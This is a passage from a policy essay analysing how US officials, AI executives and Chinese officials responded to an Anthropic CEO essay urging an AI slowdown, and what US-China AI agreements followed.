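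In the game model, these officials treat W, the winner's advantage, as close to 1 and C as low, the combination that most favours racing. The New Indian Express makes the same point about Trump's slogan and about Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that, if China led in AI, "nothing else would matter". Amodei explicitly agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, so his essay gave the administration no reason to revise its estimate of W.

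The reactions show at most that the warning did not change the officials' public position, not that the essay persuaded them to race. In 2025, the administration had already published a plan to win, and Cruz had used China as an argument against regulation. A text that left out China might have failed too, because officials who regard loss of control as a hoax have no reason to act on a warning about it.

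The response may also have depended on who made the appeal. The New Indian Express notes that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March. Trump also had financial reasons to reassure people, since TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* reported that shares in AI companies fell after the warnings.

Commercial interests affected every side of the argument. The New Indian Express reports that an earlier plan for an industry regulator failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI each telephoned the president to object that the regulator would entrench the three leading AI companies. Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, and tighter controls on Chinese rivals would probably help it commercially. Transformer describes how companies have used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and weaker regulation. A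 company's support for a framing is therefore poor evidence that the framing persuaded it.

Some other executives endorsed the more convenient parts of the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk broadly supported it, but TVN24 noted that they did not address its proposals about China. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed evaluators and deliberate pacing but warned against leaving oversight to a few companies, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Mark Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown and said that Meta had delayed a product over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same.

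### What Beijing took from them

Chinese officials focused on the passages about keeping China behind. Asked about the essay on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for cooperation and said that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve American hegemony. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the Chinese government saw calls to slow down as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

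Yet Chinese leaders had accepted much of the shared-risk message before Amodei wrote. Xi Jinping had warned explicitly of a loss of control in June, and in July he said that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. The Global Times editorial said that shutting China out would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control". Beijing could therefore acknowledge the risk and still reject the slowdown, by citing the risk as a reason to stop restricting China's access to technology.

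Chinese officials may also mean something broader by "control". The day after the essay appeared, a state journal published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who accused hostile forces of using AI for propaganda that threatened China's political and ideological security. He named Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI model as examples of new cyber threats. A government with these worries can fully agree that AI must stay under human control while being as concerned about foreign influence as about AI that people can't control.

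*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times by freelance policy adviser Falcucci, argues that the essay's language left little room for talks because it called China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" before asking it to negotiate. Falcucci cites a study that found describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. He would rather talk about what everyone stands to lose, as negotiators did during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

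More polite wording would probably have helped, but China might still have refused, because it also objected to what the essay proposed. Like the Baruch Plan in 1946, the proposal would have kept the country that was behind from catching up. It would also have tightened chip controls.

### AI as a public good

In China's framing, AI should benefit every country, and the main danger is that a few countries or companies will keep it for themselves. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host there. Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn as a way to make AI a public good for the international community.

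The framing appeals to countries that can't build advanced AI. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Countries that share the rest have good reason to like a proposal that promises them access and a say in the rules.

The offer also suits China. If AI is a public good, American chip controls look like hoarding. The country that founds the organisation can also expect a large say in how it works, and China gains supporters among poorer countries without limiting its own research. The offer may still be sincere, since states often propose things that benefit both themselves and others. But Washington can easily dismiss it as self-serving, much as Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay.

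The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called AI safety a global public good, but China applies the term to AI itself. Calling AI a public good discourages countries from hoarding it, but gives them no reason to build it slowly, because they should want more of a public good sooner.

### What the two governments agreed

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The difference may be partly about the agenda. Talks about superintelligence would naturally focus on the most advanced systems,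 whereas talks about AI could also cover chips and access. The next exchange was due by November.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It resembles the first of Amodei's three steps, but as announced it sets no limit on how fast companies may advance.

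Neither agreement requires a government to slow down, so one that still wants to win can accept both, which may explain why they were possible. Before the summit, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, had told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown "might not be the right frame" for China. She recommended sharing good cybersecurity practices and preventing terrorists from misusing AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. This approach doesn't depend on trust and works well for precautions that barely slow a country down, but less well for those that would let a rival overtake.

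The dialogue was scheduled before the appeals to slow down, so they can't have done much to bring it about. After a summit in Beijing in May, China said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, although the White House did not confirm it. In November 2024, the two countries had agreed not to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Korea Times also mentions existing talks between the American Treasury and Chinese economic planners about financial stability and the misuse of AI.

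Security incidents are another plausible cause. The attack on Hugging Face came before both the letter and the essay, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for writing. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind after its own incidents, before he called on the industry to slow down. An official who agreed to an incident channel in September could have been reacting to the incidents, the warnings or the need to announce something at a summit. All of these happened within three months, so it is impossible to say how much difference the framing made.

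### Slowing down without China

By the end of November, Amodei was concentrating on American law, and he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei called a pause undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

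Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and would take control in January, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were already proposing to ban superintelligence. New laws therefore seemed more likely than in September, though voters may have chosen Democrats for many reasons other than AI.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objected that Amodei now said little about international coordination. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which thinks that safety needs many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume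 as slowly as it could without losing. The plan begins with a sacrifice instead of a warning, so Chinese officials would have something to observe. But they would probably also notice that the United States was still prepared to race.

In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questioned the assumption that each month of slowdown shortens the American lead by a month. Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind, but the article estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies. If American companies moved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

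The article considers two kinds of slowdown. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models for longer might not shrink the lead at all, and could even widen it. This gives Washington a reason to be cautious even if it distrusts Beijing and accepts that AI is improving fast. However, a delayed release doesn't slow progress inside the company, where the new model could already be helping to build the next one. A rival that published less while continuing its research might look to Beijing much like one that was racing in secret.
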